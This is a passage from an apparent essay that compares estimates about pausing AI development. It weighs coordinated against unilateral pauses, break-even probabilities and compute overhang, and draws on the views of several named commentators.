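The estimates in the first three rows support a coordinated pause that both sides would observe. Johnson, who fears that China would gain an advantage, could accept such a pause without changing his mind about the danger of a Chinese victory. The estimates in the fourth and fifth rows count against a pause even if compliance is perfect. Better inspectors would not persuade Belrose, for example, because she objects that researchers learn too little during a pause and that progress is too sudden afterwards.

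A coordinated pause can also be harmful when a unilateral one is not. If enforcing the pause raised the risk of a lasting tyranny by more than 8 percentage points, that would cancel the whole gain in the second row. A company that slows down only as much as its lead allows needs no such enforcement. An international pause might also last much longer than a unilateral one, which would increase the losses from delaying AI's benefits.

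The first row's break-even probability of 24 percent is the highest in the table, but it applies only to a short pause, which removes 7.5 of the 75 points of risk before overhang adds 2 back. It doesn't imply that people who accept the row's estimates should want a long unilateral halt. If the US stopped alone for long enough to remove most of the remaining risk, it would almost certainly lose the lead. The table also doesn't include Lifland's main reason for an opening pause, which is that it might lead to an agreement.

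Mowshowitz thinks sincere disagreements about AI policy usually come from different expectations about how fast AI will progress and what it will be able to do. This could explain much of the difference between the first and fourth rows, since someone who expects slower progress or weaker AI will probably see less danger. It explains less of the difference between Amodei's position in the second row and the third row, which have the same level of danger and differ mainly in how much a few months' slowdown would reduce it. If a short slowdown removes only a tenth of a 20 percent risk, overhang cancels the gain, and any chance of losing the lead makes the slowdown harmful.
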